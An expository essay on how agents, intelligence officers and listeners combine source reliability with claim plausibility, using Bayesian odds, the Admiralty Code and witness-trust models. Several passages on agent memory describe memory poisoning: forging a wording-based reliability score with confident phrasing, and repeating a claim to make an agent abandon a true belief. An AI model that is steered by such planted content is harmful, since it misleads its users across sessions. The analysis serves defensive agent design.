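# Combining source reliability with content plausibility in lasting beliefs: the minimum, the product, discounting and Dempster's rule

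## Two judgements about every report: the source and the claim

Much of what people believe comes from reports, such as testimony, instrument readings, medical opinions and web pages. The same is true of software agents that keep a memory. Some reports are false, so whoever receives one has to decide how far it should change an existing belief. That decision depends on two judgements: how much trust the source deserves, and how likely the claim was before the report arrived.

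An agent can combine the two judgements by taking the smaller of the two grades, multiplying them, discounting the report towards "don't know", or fusing several reports with a formula called Dempster's rule. Bayesian updating, the method from probability theory, is a good standard for comparing these four because all its assumptions are explicit.

Suppose a software agent keeps notes on a company's systems and believes, with probability 0.9, that the company's database is PostgreSQL. To keep the arithmetic easy, assume the only alternative is MongoDB, another common database program, with probability 0.1. The agent then reads the sentence "Confirmed: the database is now MongoDB, verified" on a web page. What should it believe now?

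### The source, the claim and the tone

Three features of that web page are easy to confuse. Source reliability is how much the source deserves trust. Content plausibility is how probable the claim is given what the agent already believes, here 0.1. Expressed confidence is how certain the wording sounds, which the writer can choose at will.

The MongoDB sentence comes from *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (Singh, 2026), a study of a memory system for AI agents. In one version of the system, a language model estimated the reliability of each statement from its phrasing. "Maybe" and "I think" lowered the score, while "confirmed" and "definitely" raised it. False statements in the style of the MongoDB sentence scored 0.96 on average, and hedged ones scored 0.25. Singh wrote the false statements and built the scorer, so the test shows that such a score can be forged but provides little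 evidence of how often a real attacker would succeed. The possibility of forgery is already a serious problem for anyone designing an agent, because whoever writes the text can set its score through the wording.

Source reliability is harder to forge, because the agent can set it from provenance, meaning the channel through which the report came. Firm wording doesn't change the fact that a page was scraped from the open web. But an attacker may manage to plant the claim in a tool that the agent trusts. Plausibility is somewhere in between. The attacker usually can't edit the agent's prior beliefs but can choose a lie that fits them, such as a claim that a company has changed databases, which companies do.

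Tone is still some evidence of whether a claim is correct. Honest speakers tend to hedge when they are unsure, and Singh treats confidence as usually matching correctness in conversation. But an agent that relies on tone can be misled in settings where someone gains by faking it.

Language models illustrate what happens when the two judgements are not kept separate. *Wavering Oracles* (2026) recommends that scientific workflows estimate confidence in the current answer separately from the credibility of incoming evidence. Of three small or older models in that study, SmolLM3-3B behaved as if every explicit suggestion were fully credible, whether or not it was correct. GPT-4o-mini resisted even correct suggestions. Only Qwen3-4B came close to the desirable policy of accepting good corrections and rejecting bad ones.

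### Odds and the weight of evidence

Bayes' rule is easiest to use with odds. The odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 0.1 means odds of 1 to 9. The rule then reads:

odds after the report = odds before the report × (chance of this report if the claim is true ÷ chance of this report if the claim is false)

Suppose the web page belongs to a source that is right 80% of the time, whichever database the company uses. The chance of a MongoDB report is 0.8 if the claim is true and 0.2 if it is false, so the report multiplies the odds by 4, from 1/9 to 4/9. The probability of MongoDB roughly triples, from 0.1 to about 0.31, but the claim is still more likely to be false than true.

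Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. The logarithm of the factor is called the weight of evidence, and I. J. Good's *Weight of Evidence* gives the rule as "initial log-odds plus weight of evidence = final log-odds". Alan Turing used this method to break ciphers and measured evidence in decibans. A value in decibans is ten times the base-10 logarithm. Good (1979), in *A. M. Turing's statistical work in World War II*, describes a deciban or half-deciban as about the smallest change in evidence that human intuition can detect. In decibans, the agent's log-odds for MongoDB start at −9.5, the report adds 6.0, and they end at −3.5.

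That sum already includes the claim's plausibility, as the −9.5. Good argues that the weight of a piece of evidence can depend only on how probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true and how probable it is if the hypothesis is false, and not on the hypothesis's prior probability. So an agent that also marks the report down because MongoDB sounds unlikely is counting the same doubt twice. Suppose it multiplies the source's 0.8 by the claim's 0.1 and treats the result, 0.08, as the chance that the report is right. The factor drops from 4 to about 0.09, and the probability of MongoDB falls from 0.1 to about 0.01, even though the report supports MongoDB and its source is right four times in five.

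It is sometimes right to trust a source less because of what it claims. A source may be less reliable on some kinds of claim than on others, and an agent that knows this should include it in the two chances in the formula. A strange claim is also a reason to trust its source less. *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust* (2019) gives the example of someone who tells you that the Earth is flat. You should then find the idea very slightly more likely than before, and the speaker less reliable. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) reports that people do seem to update their beliefs about both the claim and the source. But the loss of trust should affect only how the agent treats the source's later reports. Applying it to the first report as well would again count the claim's implausibility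 twice.

### Two meanings of "reliability 0.2"

So far "reliability" has meant the chance that the source is right. Many authors use the word differently, and at low values the two meanings lead to opposite conclusions.

*Modeling Partially Reliable Information Sources* (Haenni and Hartmann, 2005) describes a family of models. In the "occasional liar" model, the source knows the truth and reports it with a certain probability. If that probability is 0.2 and the question is yes or no, a report multiplies the odds of its claim by 0.2/0.8, or one quarter, so it counts as evidence against the claim. The MongoDB page would lower the agent's probability for its claim from 0.1 to about 0.03.

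In their "perfect/randomizer" model, 0.2 is the chance that the source is informative; otherwise it answers at random. If the random answer is a fair coin flip, the source is right in the 20% of cases where it is informative and in half of the other 80%, for a total of 60%. The factor is 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and the page raises MongoDB from 0.1 to about 0.14.

An agent that mixes up the two can come to doubt a true claim because sources confirm it. Suppose it gives unknown web pages a 0.2, meaning only that it knows little about them, but its software treats the number as the chance that a page is right. A page correctly stating that the database is PostgreSQL will then lower the agent's belief in PostgreSQL from 0.9 to about 0.69, and a second, independent page will lower it to 0.36. An attacker could use this to make the agent give up a true belief by repeating the claim.

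Both meanings are useful. A source that is always wrong is as informative as one that is always right, provided the agent knows that it is always wrong. Following work by Dubois and Denœux, Pichon's *Equivalence of Correction and Fusion Schemes Under Meta-Independence of Sources* distinguishes irrelevant sources from lying ones. The agent should replace an irrelevant source's report with "don't know" and a lying source's report with its opposite. Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020), in *Formal models of source reliability*, point out that assuming from the start that no source lies systematically may make beliefs more accurate where such liars are rare, because the agent then won't mistake honest sources for liars. For a web page of unknown quality, the second meaning is usually more sensible.

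Even then, the weight of the report depends on more than the 0.2, because the random answer need not be a fair coin flip. The report multiplies the odds by only about 1.3 if an uninformative source would name MongoDB nine times in ten anyway, and by 3.5 if it would do so one time in ten.

The effect of a report also depends on the number of possible answers. Singh uses the first meaning and spreads the remaining probability evenly over the alternatives. A report rated 0.2 then counts against its claim if there are two candidate databases, has no effect if there are five, and counts in favour by a factor of 2.25 if there are ten.

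### One report and many

"Combining" can mean either merging an agent's grades for the source and content of a single report into one number, or merging several reports into one belief.

Bayesian updating adds up the weights of evidence from different reports, as long as the reports are independent given the truth. Three independent pages, each from a source that is right 80% of the time, provide a total of 18 decibans and raise the probability of MongoDB from 0.1 to about 0.88. If two of the pages copied the first, the agent has only 6 decibans and should raise the probability only to 0.31.

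The four rules do not all do the same job:

- The minimum rule takes the smaller of the values given. Within one report, a source grade of 0.2 and a wording score of 0.96 give 0.2.
- The product rule multiplies the source's reliability by the content grade, which here gives 0.192. The two rules part company when both grades are middling: 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.5 under the minimum and 0.25 under the product.
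- Discounting keeps a share of the report equal to the source's reliability and turns the rest into "don't know". Denœux (2026), in *Uncertainty modelling in AI and engineering*, gives the case of a vehicle's sensor with a 10% chance of malfunction, where 0.9 stays with the reading and 0.1 goes to "don't know".
- Dempster's rule works across reports. It multiplies the degrees of support from independent sources, drops the contradictory combinations and rescales what is left.

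The minimum can also combine reports with each other. Unlike addition, it is idempotent, meaning that hearing the same thing twice changes nothing. Within a report, the minimum and the product yield only another grade, and the agent still has to decide which kind of reliability that grade expresses before it can update its beliefs.

### Why storage raises the stakes

A mistake in a lasting belief, one that the agent stores and starts from next time, affects every later update, whereas a mistake in a single answer does harm only once.

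Suppose the agent had taken the wording score of 0.96 as the chance that the page was right. The factor would be 24, and that one page would raise the probability of MongoDB from 0.1 to 0.73. The agent would store this wrong belief and use it as the starting point for weighing later evidence. Three independent corrections, each from a source that is right 80% of the time, would be needed to bring the probability back to 0.1 or below. Memory poisoning is attractive for this reason, since an attacker who places false content in an agent's memory once can profit from it in later sessions.

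A stored error can also prevent its own correction. *Belief Memory* (2026) gives the example of an agent that has noted "API X failed" about an outside service. The agent becomes less likely to try the service again, so it misses the observations that would show the note is out of date. If it stored the conclusion without recording how uncertain it was, it cannot recover that uncertainty from memory and has to rebuild the case for the alternatives from new evidence.

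### Four tests for a rule

The simplest test is how little the belief moves when an attacker sends a false claim in the most confident wording available, over a channel that deserves little trust, perhaps many times.

Conflict is a separate matter because honest sources also contradict each other. When two do, a rule may produce an answer between theirs, return "don't know", adopt the stronger source's answer, or produce a third answer that neither source thought likely.

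An agent is well calibrated when its stated degrees of belief match how often the claims turn out true. About 30% of the claims to which it gives 0.3 should be true. Calibration is usually measured by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for true and 0 for false. Lower scores are better. If an agent gives 0.9 to the claim that a database is MongoDB when it is PostgreSQL, it scores 0.81 on that claim, whereas an agent that gives 0.1 scores 0.01.

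The Brier score also rewards an agent for learning something, which calibration alone does not. Suppose a tenth of a large number of companies have moved to MongoDB. An agent that ignores all reports and always answers 0.1 is perfectly calibrated, with an average score of 0.09. An agent that updates by Bayes' rule on one report per company, from a source that is right 80% of the time, is also calibrated, but has a better score of about 0.075. So a rule that protects an agent by making it ignore reports will worsen its Brier score when those reports are informative.

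The last test is how many reports it takes to reverse a belief, meaning to move its probability past one half. The table starts from a probability of 0.1 for MongoDB and assumes that the reports are independent and all name MongoDB.

| How the agent reads each report | Factor | Weight (decibans) | MongoDB after one report | Reports to pass one half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right 80% of the time | 4 | +6.0 | 0.31 | 2 |
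| Informative 20% of the time, otherwise a coin flip | 1.5 | +1.8 | 0.14 | 6 |
| Right 20% of the time | 0.25 | −6.0 | 0.03 | never |
| Wording score of 0.96 taken as the chance of being right | 24 | +13.8 | 0.73 | 1 |

A high number in the last column is good if the reports are false. But if the company really has changed its database, the agent will receive that many true reports before it accepts the change.

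## Intelligence reports: a letter for the source and a number for the content

Military intelligence officers use a standard scale to grade the source with a letter and the claim with a number, so "B2" on a report means that the source is usually reliable and the claim is probably true. The British Admiralty's Naval Intelligence Division developed this scale during the Second World War. NATO now uses it, and it is called the Admiralty Code or the NATO System. The table shortens the definitions in Icard (2024), *A Dynamic Logic for Information Evaluation in Intelligence*.

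| Letter | The source | Number | The claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable: no doubts, a perfect record | 1 | Confirmed: other independent sources confirm it |
| B | Usually reliable: minor doubts, right most of the time | 2 | Probably true: no confirmation, but it fits the other information |
| C | Fairly reliable: some doubts, has been right before | 3 | Possibly true: it agrees with some of the other information |
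| D | Not usually reliable: serious doubts, has been right before | 4 | Doubtfully true: possible, but there is no other information |
| E | Unreliable: a record of false information | 5 | Improbable: other information contradicts it |
| F | No basis for a judgement | 6 | No basis for a judgement |

The letter expresses source reliability, which here means the chance that the source is right, because officers judge it mainly by how often the source's earlier reports turned out to be true. The number expresses content plausibility, which NATO calls credibility and the US Army used to call accuracy. F and 6 mean "don't know" and are not bad grades. Icard points out that the wording of 4 is muddled, because a claim on which the officer has no other information fits 4 and 6 equally well.

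NATO's 2003 standard for intelligence reports requires officers to consider the two grades "independently of each other", and the alliance's 2016 doctrine does too. Otherwise, an officer might raise a claim from 3 to 2 because it comes from a B source, and a reader who then gave the report extra weight for its B would count the source's reputation twice.

The scale has no rule for combining the two grades into one value. A B5 report comes from a usually reliable source but contradicts other information, while an E1 report comes from a source with a record of false information but is confirmed by independent sources. The scale doesn't determine which of the two a commander should believe more. The order of the grades settles easy cases, such as A1 against B2. But even without F and 6, the grades form 25 combinations, which make 300 pairs, and in 100 of those pairs one report has the better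 source while the other has the better content.

### How officers read the grades

Samet (1975), in *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence*, gave all 100 of these pairs to 37 US Army captains who had nearly finished a course for intelligence officers. In each problem, two reports disagreed about which of two camps the enemy was about to attack, and the captains saw only the reports' grades. They chose the report with the better content grade 72% of the time, and 78% when they repeated the task two weeks later. Only one captain chose the report with the better source grade in most problems on both occasions.

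The captains also estimated the probability that a claim was true, given both grades or only one of them. These are their average answers:

| Content grade | A | B | C | D | E | No letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.38 |
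| 5 | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| No number | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.36 | 0.18 | |

The captains believed E1 far more than B5, at 0.75 against 0.31. Taking the smaller of the two single-grade figures would have given 0.18 for E1 and 0.21 for B5, and multiplying them would have given 0.17 and 0.15. The captains' answers look more like a weighted average, with about four fifths of the weight on content. One step down in content lowered belief in a report about as much as two steps down in reliability. When Samet analysed each captain's answers separately, the content grade explained 71% of the variation on average and the source grade 22%. Content mattered more for 33 of the 37 captains.

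Averaging can go wrong by letting mild support lower a belief. The captains gave a claim graded 1 (confirmed) a probability of 0.93 when they saw no letter, but only 0.87 when it came with a C. Yet they thought a C source was right 57% of the time, so its support should have raised the figure slightly. They may have had a reason to lower it, though. Most of them expected the two grades to match, so they probably assumed that a 1 with no letter came from an A source, and a C meant the source was less reliable than that.

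Officers who assign the grades also tend to match the letter to the number. Icard describes a 1968 study by Baker, McKendry and Mace of 695 graded reports from US field exercises. In 87% of the reports, the letter and the number had the same rank, as in A1, B2 or C3. B2 alone made up three quarters of all the reports. Officers never used 21 of the 36 possible combinations, including B5 and E1.

This doesn't prove that the officers broke the rule. Even if an officer judges the source and the claim separately, the grades can match, because good sources tend to report things that other sources confirm. An improbable claim is also some evidence against its source. Ten of Samet's captains seem to have read "independent" in a stronger sense. Asked how likely each number was for a report with a given letter, they answered one in six every time, as if the source's reliability had no bearing on the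 claim. The other 27 expected matching grades. But 24 of the 37 said that they couldn't truly make the two judgements independently, which is more direct evidence that the instruction fails in practice. The large number of B2s also suggests habit or caution. Irwin and Mandel have proposed that B2 is a safe grade for the officer, since it presents the report as valuable without sounding overconfident.

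Content may not always dominate. In another study that Icard cites, 55 officers rated 40 messages, and credibility accounted for 57% of the messages' judged quality. But when David Mandel, Daniel Irwin and colleagues asked intelligence analysts how likely information was to be accurate, they found no sign that the analysts weighted the two grades unequally. In *The effect of source reliability and information credibility on judgments of information* (Kelly, Budescu and colleagues, 2025), 74 analysts and 175 non-experts rated information on several qualities, and their ratings of trustworthiness depended more on the source. The weight readers give each grade therefore seems to depend partly on the question. Samet asked whether an attack would happen, and the content grade should count for a lot there because it already sums up all the other evidence.

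If content does dominate, that is a problem, because officers grade content less consistently than they grade the source. In a follow-up by Baker and Mace, officers on an intelligence course disagreed with the instructors' answer about 15% of the time for the source and 49% of the time for the content. A flow diagram meant to guide them to the right grade did not help.

### What a grade means as a probability

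Samet's captains largely agreed on the order of the 25 combinations. The average rank correlation between two captains was 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement. They disagreed much more about the probabilities. They put "possibly true" anywhere from 0.40 to 0.80, a sixfold difference in odds, or nearly 8 decibans. That is more than the 6 decibans provided by a report from a source that is right 80% of the time. The widest spread was for E1, which one captain put at 0.35 and another at 1.00.

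Individual readers are also inconsistent with themselves, especially when the grades conflict. Mandel, Irwin and colleagues asked analysts to judge the same information twice and found that their answers shifted more for combinations such as A5 and E1 than for A1 and E5. Their samples were small, and their measure of inconsistency tended to come out lower for extreme answers, which matching grades produce. Kelly and colleagues therefore used larger samples and a measure that tends to come out slightly higher for extreme answers. They too found that both analysts and non-experts repeated their own ratings more closely when the two grades agreed.

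None of these experiments shows which reader is right. The reports were hypothetical, so there were no outcomes against which to check anyone's calibration.

### A logic that starts from the content

Icard proposes a fixed procedure in place of these private ones. It belongs to dynamic belief revision, a branch of logic that describes how new information reorders the situations a person considers possible. The content grade gives each situation a starting rank from 1, the most plausible, to 5, the least. The source's letter then shifts the ranks:

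- An A moves situations in which the message is true 3 ranks towards 1, a B moves them 2 ranks and a C moves them 1.
- A D moves them 1 rank towards 5, and an E moves them 2.
- Situations in which the message is false move by the same amount in the opposite direction, and no rank can go beyond 1 or 5.
- An F changes nothing.

If the content grade is 6, there is no starting rank to shift, so the letter alone determines the message's rank. An A gives it rank 1, a B rank 2, and so on down to rank 5 for an E.

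In Icard's example, a source in a hostile country sends the message "My country is building 8 nuclear submarines". The officer considers two pieces of evidence, a delivery of eight submarine hulls and a decision to buy new nuclear reactors. The source is rated D for reliability.

| Evidence that holds | Message true: before → after | Message false: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Hulls and reactors | 1 → 2 | 5 → 4 |
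| Hulls only | 2 → 3 | 4 → 3 |
| Reactors only | 3 → 4 | 3 → 2 |
| Neither | 6 → 4 | 6 → 2 |

Suppose the hulls have arrived but the country is not buying reactors. The message drops from "probably true" to "possibly true". Its denial rises to the same rank, so the officer no longer has a reason to favour either. If neither piece of evidence holds, the officer starts with no view and ends up favouring the denial, only because a D source asserted the message.

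The procedure thus treats D and E sources as more likely wrong than right. But the definition of E also covers incompetence, which may be better read as "don't know".

The rule roughly resembles Bayesian updating. The starting rank corresponds to the prior log-odds, and each letter adds a fixed amount, whatever the claim. But ranks can't go below 1 or above 5, so when an officer applies the rule repeatedly, the result can depend on the order of the reports, which it would not under Bayes' rule. Suppose an A source and an E source both assert a claim that starts at 4. If the A report comes first, the claim moves to 1 and then to 3. If the E report comes first, it moves to 5 and then to 2.

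The sizes of the steps are a bigger problem. Icard designed the logic to fit the finding that people judge a report mainly by its content and use the source's reliability only to adjust that judgment, but the logic's adjustments are very large. For a claim that starts at 3, changing the source from A to E moves the result from 1 to 5, the whole length of the scale. Samet's captains lowered their estimate only from 0.74 to 0.40. An A4 report, a doubtful claim that nobody else has confirmed, comes out at 1, the rank for "confirmed", but the captains gave it 0.55. B5 and E1 both come out at 3, although the captains considered E1 more than twice as likely to be true.

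Icard concedes that the step sizes may seem somewhat arbitrary. A simpler version, with three levels for each grade, reverses the captains' ordering of the two reports. Reports like B5 average 2.5 and reports like E1 average 3.5, and the lower average counts as more credible. Icard welcomes this result because it matches a classification of messages that ranks an honest mistake above a truth told by someone trying to deceive. That may be a sensible way to judge informants, but a commander who wants to know whether an attack is coming needs the probability that the claim is true.

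### Whether to keep the grades apart

The best reason for storing two grades is that officers may later have to revise one of them. In Samet's table, B2 and D1 have the same average probability, 0.81. Suppose an officer stores only that number and then learns that the source invented its reports. If the report was a B2, no other source had confirmed the claim, and the officer should now believe it less. If it was a D1, other sources had confirmed it, and losing this one hardly matters. The officer needs the two grades to know which case applies. Even these don't record which other sources confirmed the claim, so they don't help if one of those sources turns out to have invented its reports.

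But readers merge the grades anyway, and each does it differently. Two commanders with the same E1 report could act on probabilities of 0.35 and 1.00. Readers also usually know less about the source and the evidence than the officer who graded them. Samet therefore recommended giving each report a single probability based on everything known about the claim, including the source's record. Of the 37 captains, 21 favoured a single scale of some kind. Samet recognised that officers might not be able to give calibrated probabilities, and suggested training them with feedback on how their estimates turned out.

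Under Samet's plan, the organisation would still keep a running record of each source's reliability, perhaps with separate figures for different subjects, and use it when nothing else was known about a claim. The organisation could go further and store both grades with every report, computing the single probability by a fixed rule whenever someone needed it. All readers would then get the same number, and an officer who learned that a source was a fabricator could change the letter and recompute the probability.

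## A witness of unknown reliability: Bayesian updating of belief and trust together

Intelligence officers can usually judge a source by its record, but a court often has no record to use because a witness may be a stranger who testifies about a single event. Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2024), in *Knowledge through social networks*, describe two options for a listener in this position. The listener can assume that strangers are moderately reliable, say right two times in three, and keep that estimate fixed. Or the listener can judge the witness by the testimony and lose some trust in anyone who says something unlikely.

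Bayes' rule justifies judging witnesses' reliability by what they say, which seems so natural that some philosophers have treated it as the rational solution. But an agent that stores only its latest belief and its latest level of trust will apply the rule wrongly.

### The Bovens-Hartmann model

The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann set out a simple model in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003). It works like the "perfect/randomizer" model described earlier, except that the agent also updates its opinion of the witness. The witness is informative, or "reliable", with probability ρ and otherwise says "yes" with probability a, whatever the truth.

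Let h be the probability of the claim before the witness speaks. The agent assumes that the truth of the claim has no influence on whether the witness is reliable. A "yes" can then come about in these ways:

- The claim is true and the witness is reliable: hρ.
- The claim is true and an unreliable witness happens to say "yes": h(1 − ρ)a.
- The claim is false and an unreliable witness happens to say "yes": (1 − h)(1 − ρ)a.

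Together these add up to hρ + (1 − ρ)a. The agent's new belief is the share of that total in which the claim is true, and its new trust is the share in which the witness is reliable:

belief after "yes" = h(ρ + (1 − ρ)a) ÷ (hρ + (1 − ρ)a)

trust after "yes" = hρ ÷ (hρ + (1 − ρ)a)

The table shows the results when ρ and a are both 0.5.

| Testimony | Claim before | Claim after | Trust after |
|---|---|---|---|
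| One witness, even-odds claim | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| One witness, unlikely claim | 0.01 | 0.029 | 0.02 |
| Two independent witnesses, unlikely claim | 0.01 | 0.083 | 0.056 in each |

One witness's report multiplies the odds of the claim by 3 in both cases, which is 4.8 decibans. The unlikely claim reaches a probability of only 0.029 because it started at 0.01. The agent's trust in the witness falls from 0.5 to 0.02, but that drop should affect only how the agent weighs the witness's later reports.

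A second witness who independently says the same thing raises trust in the first from 0.02 to 0.056, because two guessers would agree on a false claim only a quarter of the time. Five such witnesses would raise the claim's probability above one half.

A "yes" multiplies the odds that the witness is reliable by h ÷ a, so trust rises if the claim's prior probability, h, is higher than a, the chance that a guesser would assert it. That chance is often far below one half. Suppose a witness says which of a hotel's 1,000 rooms a guest stayed in. The claim had a prior probability of 0.001, and a guesser would have named that room with the same probability. Trust that started at 0.5 therefore stays there, while belief in the claim rises from 0.001 to about 0.5. An agent that always set a to 0.5 would come to distrust any witness who gave details.

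### Witnesses who are worse than chance

Another philosopher, Erik Olsson, developed a model in which a source's reliability is the chance that it is right, from 0 (always wrong) to 1 (always right). The agent doesn't know this chance, so it spreads its belief over the possible values and weighs each report by the expected value, M. A "yes" multiplies the odds of the claim by M ÷ (1 − M), so it counts against the claim if M is below one half.

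The two models give different results when a witness gives inconsistent answers. Merdes and colleagues consider a witness who says "yes", "no" and "yes" about the same claim. In the Bovens-Hartmann model, a reliable witness never makes a mistake, so this one must be guessing. Trust drops to zero, and the agent's belief returns to where it started. In Olsson's model, the witness may be right two thirds of the time.

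Olsson's model also shows how little one source can prove about its own reliability. In simulations, researchers usually start the agent with an average trust of two thirds. They use a distribution called beta(2, 1), in which the weight on each possible reliability is proportional to that reliability. If the agent considers all of the source's reports on one claim together, Bayes' rule then reduces to a short formula:

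factor for the claim = (number of "yes" reports + 1) ÷ (number of "no" reports + 1)

Eight "yes" reports and two "no" reports multiply the odds of a claim by 3, which raises belief in it from 0.5 to 0.75. With 800 and 200, belief rises only to 0.80, and more reports in the same proportion would never raise it past 0.80. If a source says "yes" 80% of the time, the claim may be true and the source right 80% of the time, or the claim may be false and the source wrong 80% of the time. The reports fit both explanations equally well, and only the agent's initial trust in the source favours one of them. Merdes and colleagues make the general point that this initial trust keeps its influence as reports accumulate, unlike an initial belief about the claim.

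### Do people update in both directions?

Collins and colleagues ran five experiments on the link between source and message. In one, 99 people, mostly from mailing lists at Lund University, rated how convincing several claims were on a scale from 0 to 10, then rated them again after learning who had made each one. One claim, that Valium is among the best remedies for a severe cough, came from either a clinical nurse specialist or a drug addict. In a companion experiment, 131 people rated the sources before and after hearing their claims. The researchers repeated each of these two experiments with 79 paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk.

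The table gives the average change in rating, with the 95% interval in brackets. The effect size is the change divided by the standard deviation across participants.

| What changed | First samples | Effect size | Mechanical Turk | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief, reliable source | +1.84 (1.37 to 2.30) | 1.31 | +2.23 (1.76 to 2.70) | 1.58 |
| Belief, unreliable source | −0.72 (−1.15 to −0.29) | −0.49 | −1.73 (−2.28 to −1.18) | −1.08 |
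| Trust, expected claim | +0.45 (0.18 to 0.74) | 0.49 | +0.51 (0.20 to 0.83) | 0.56 |
| Trust, unexpected claim | −1.12 (−1.43 to −0.80) | −0.82 | −0.20 (−0.64 to 0.22) | −0.18 |

The loss of trust after an unexpected claim did not clearly replicate, perhaps because the claims were not unexpected enough. People in the first belief experiment gave them an average initial rating of 2.96, but those on Mechanical Turk gave them 4.31, close to the middle of the scale. Both models predict little loss of trust for a claim that the listener finds almost as likely as not.

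Collins and colleagues count the drop in belief after an unreliable source as support for Olsson's model, because a Bovens-Hartmann witness can never make a claim less likely by asserting it. But participants first rated each claim without knowing its source, and they may have assumed that a sensible person had made it, much as Samet's captains probably assumed an A source when they saw no letter. If so, learning that a temperature reading came from a five-year-old with a toy weather station, one of the unreliable sources in the study, could lower its rating even among people who gave the child's word no weight.

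In the last experiment, 416 people rated a neutral claim, such as that a new medicine prevents heart attacks. Before that, one group heard the same source say something expected, another heard it say something unexpected, and a third heard nothing. The researchers never mentioned reliability. People rated the neutral claim 0.64 points higher after an expected statement than after an unexpected one (interval 0.24 to 1.05, effect size 0.38). They therefore seem to carry a change in trust over to the source's next claim without prompting, though the effect is modest.

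### The cost of updating one report at a time

Both models give the right answer if the agent considers all reports together. Errors arise when the agent stores one number for the claim and one estimate of the source's reliability, updates both after each report and throws the report away.

After a first report, the truth of the claim and the reliability of the witness are no longer independent. If the claim turns out to be false, the witness is less likely to be reliable. Storing a separate estimate for each loses that connection. Merdes and colleagues explain that an agent which ignores it gives too much weight to later reports that fit its beliefs and too little to those that don't. The order of the reports then also affects the result, although it shouldn't.

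The agent that gives MongoDB a probability of 0.1 hears from one source five times that the database is MongoDB. The source makes a new check before each report, and the agent's trust in it starts at an average of two thirds. The table compares the exact answer under Olsson's model with the answers from the step-by-step shortcut and from an agent that assumes throughout that the source is right two times in three.

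| "MongoDB" reports | Exact belief | Step-by-step belief | Step-by-step trust | Belief with fixed trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.55 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.41 | 0.47 |
| 4 | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.31 | 0.78 |

After two reports, the step-by-step agent's trust is below one half, so it treats each further report of MongoDB as evidence for PostgreSQL. After five, it thinks MongoDB is less likely than it did before the first report. Its original doubt about the claim lowered its trust, and the lower trust then counted against the same claim again. If the company really has changed its database, further correct reports from this source will only strengthen the agent's mistaken belief. The same error happens to protect the agent if the source is an attacker repeating a lie.

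The shortcut does less harm in the Bovens-Hartmann model, because a guesser's "yes" is no evidence either way. With ρ and a at 0.5, five "yes" reports raise the step-by-step agent's belief from 0.10 to 0.41, while the exact answer is 0.79. The agent learns too slowly, but its belief moves in the right direction.

An agent can avoid the problem by keeping every report and recalculating from its original beliefs each time. Merdes and colleagues consider that unrealistic for people. Software can keep such a log more easily, although the calculation grows as sources and claims become more interdependent.

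### Fixed trust against updated trust

Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2018), in *How good is your evidence and how would you know?*, used simulations to measure how much the shortcut reduces accuracy in practice. Each simulated agent heard ten reports about one claim from one source. The source's true chance of being right ranged from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05, and so did the share of cases in which the claim was true. The researchers ran every combination 1,000 times and measured accuracy by the Brier score. One kind of agent started with an average trust of two thirds and updated it step by step using Olsson's rule, while the other kept its trust fixed at 0.66.

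When the agents began undecided about the claim, the two kinds were about equally accurate. Merdes and colleagues later added a step-by-step version of the Bovens-Hartmann model, which performed almost identically to Olsson's. An undecided agent can judge a source by little except its consistency, so a consistent liar can seem reliable. None of the agents recognised sources that were usually wrong, even though Olsson's model allows for them.

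The researchers then set the agents' starting belief to the actual frequency of true claims. This helped Olsson's agent estimate how reliable its source was, particularly when most claims were true or most were false. The agent also became noticeably more accurate than the fixed-trust agent when sources were usually wrong, although its errors often remained large.

But good background knowledge could make Olsson's agent worse. When sources were highly reliable and claims were nearly always true or nearly always false, it was less accurate than the fixed-trust agent. It was also less accurate than it had been without the background knowledge, because its expectations were so strong that it virtually ignored the reports. Such an agent resists lies well but is slow to learn of unusual events.

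### How a group splits

The harm can be greater when agents talk to each other. Suppose two agents see different early evidence and begin to lean in opposite directions. Each then finds the other's statements unlikely and trusts the other less. If their trust falls below one half, each begins to treat the other's statements as evidence for its own view, and talking moves their beliefs further apart. This can happen even if both care only about the truth.

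*The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust* simulated this process in networks of 50 agents over 50 rounds, using a claim that was always true. When the evidence was right 66% of the time, agents that talked and updated their trust led at first, but agents that talked and kept their trust fixed later overtook them because some of the updating groups had split permanently. With highly reliable evidence, agents that updated their trust reached the truth sooner and did not split.

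The researchers also simulated agents that never talked. These agents learned slowly, but if their trust stays fixed at 0.66 and the evidence is better than chance, they must eventually reach the truth. The researchers therefore expect them to do best in the very long run, although they did not run the simulation long enough to see this.

The larger simulations in Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow's 2024 study separate the effects of communication from those of updating trust. The researchers gave each agent in a network a "shadow" that saw the same evidence from the world but heard nothing from other agents. They called a population polarised if at least one member gave the claim a probability above 0.999 and another gave it less than 0.001. Shadows with fixed trust never polarised. Updating trust produced some polarisation even without communication, communication produced more even with fixed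 trust, and the two together could produce more than the sum of their separate effects. Larger networks polarised more often. Updating trust made surprisingly little difference to average accuracy, so a group can be polarised without its average error showing it.

Trust updating is therefore not the only cause of polarisation, or even the main one in these simulations. Agents with fixed trust can also keep a false belief if their neighbours share it, because they treat the neighbours' reports as independent evidence. *Bayesian Belief Polarization due to Differential Perceptions of Source Independence* reports a preregistered experiment in which people's beliefs moved apart when they disagreed about which of two groups of sources was more independent.

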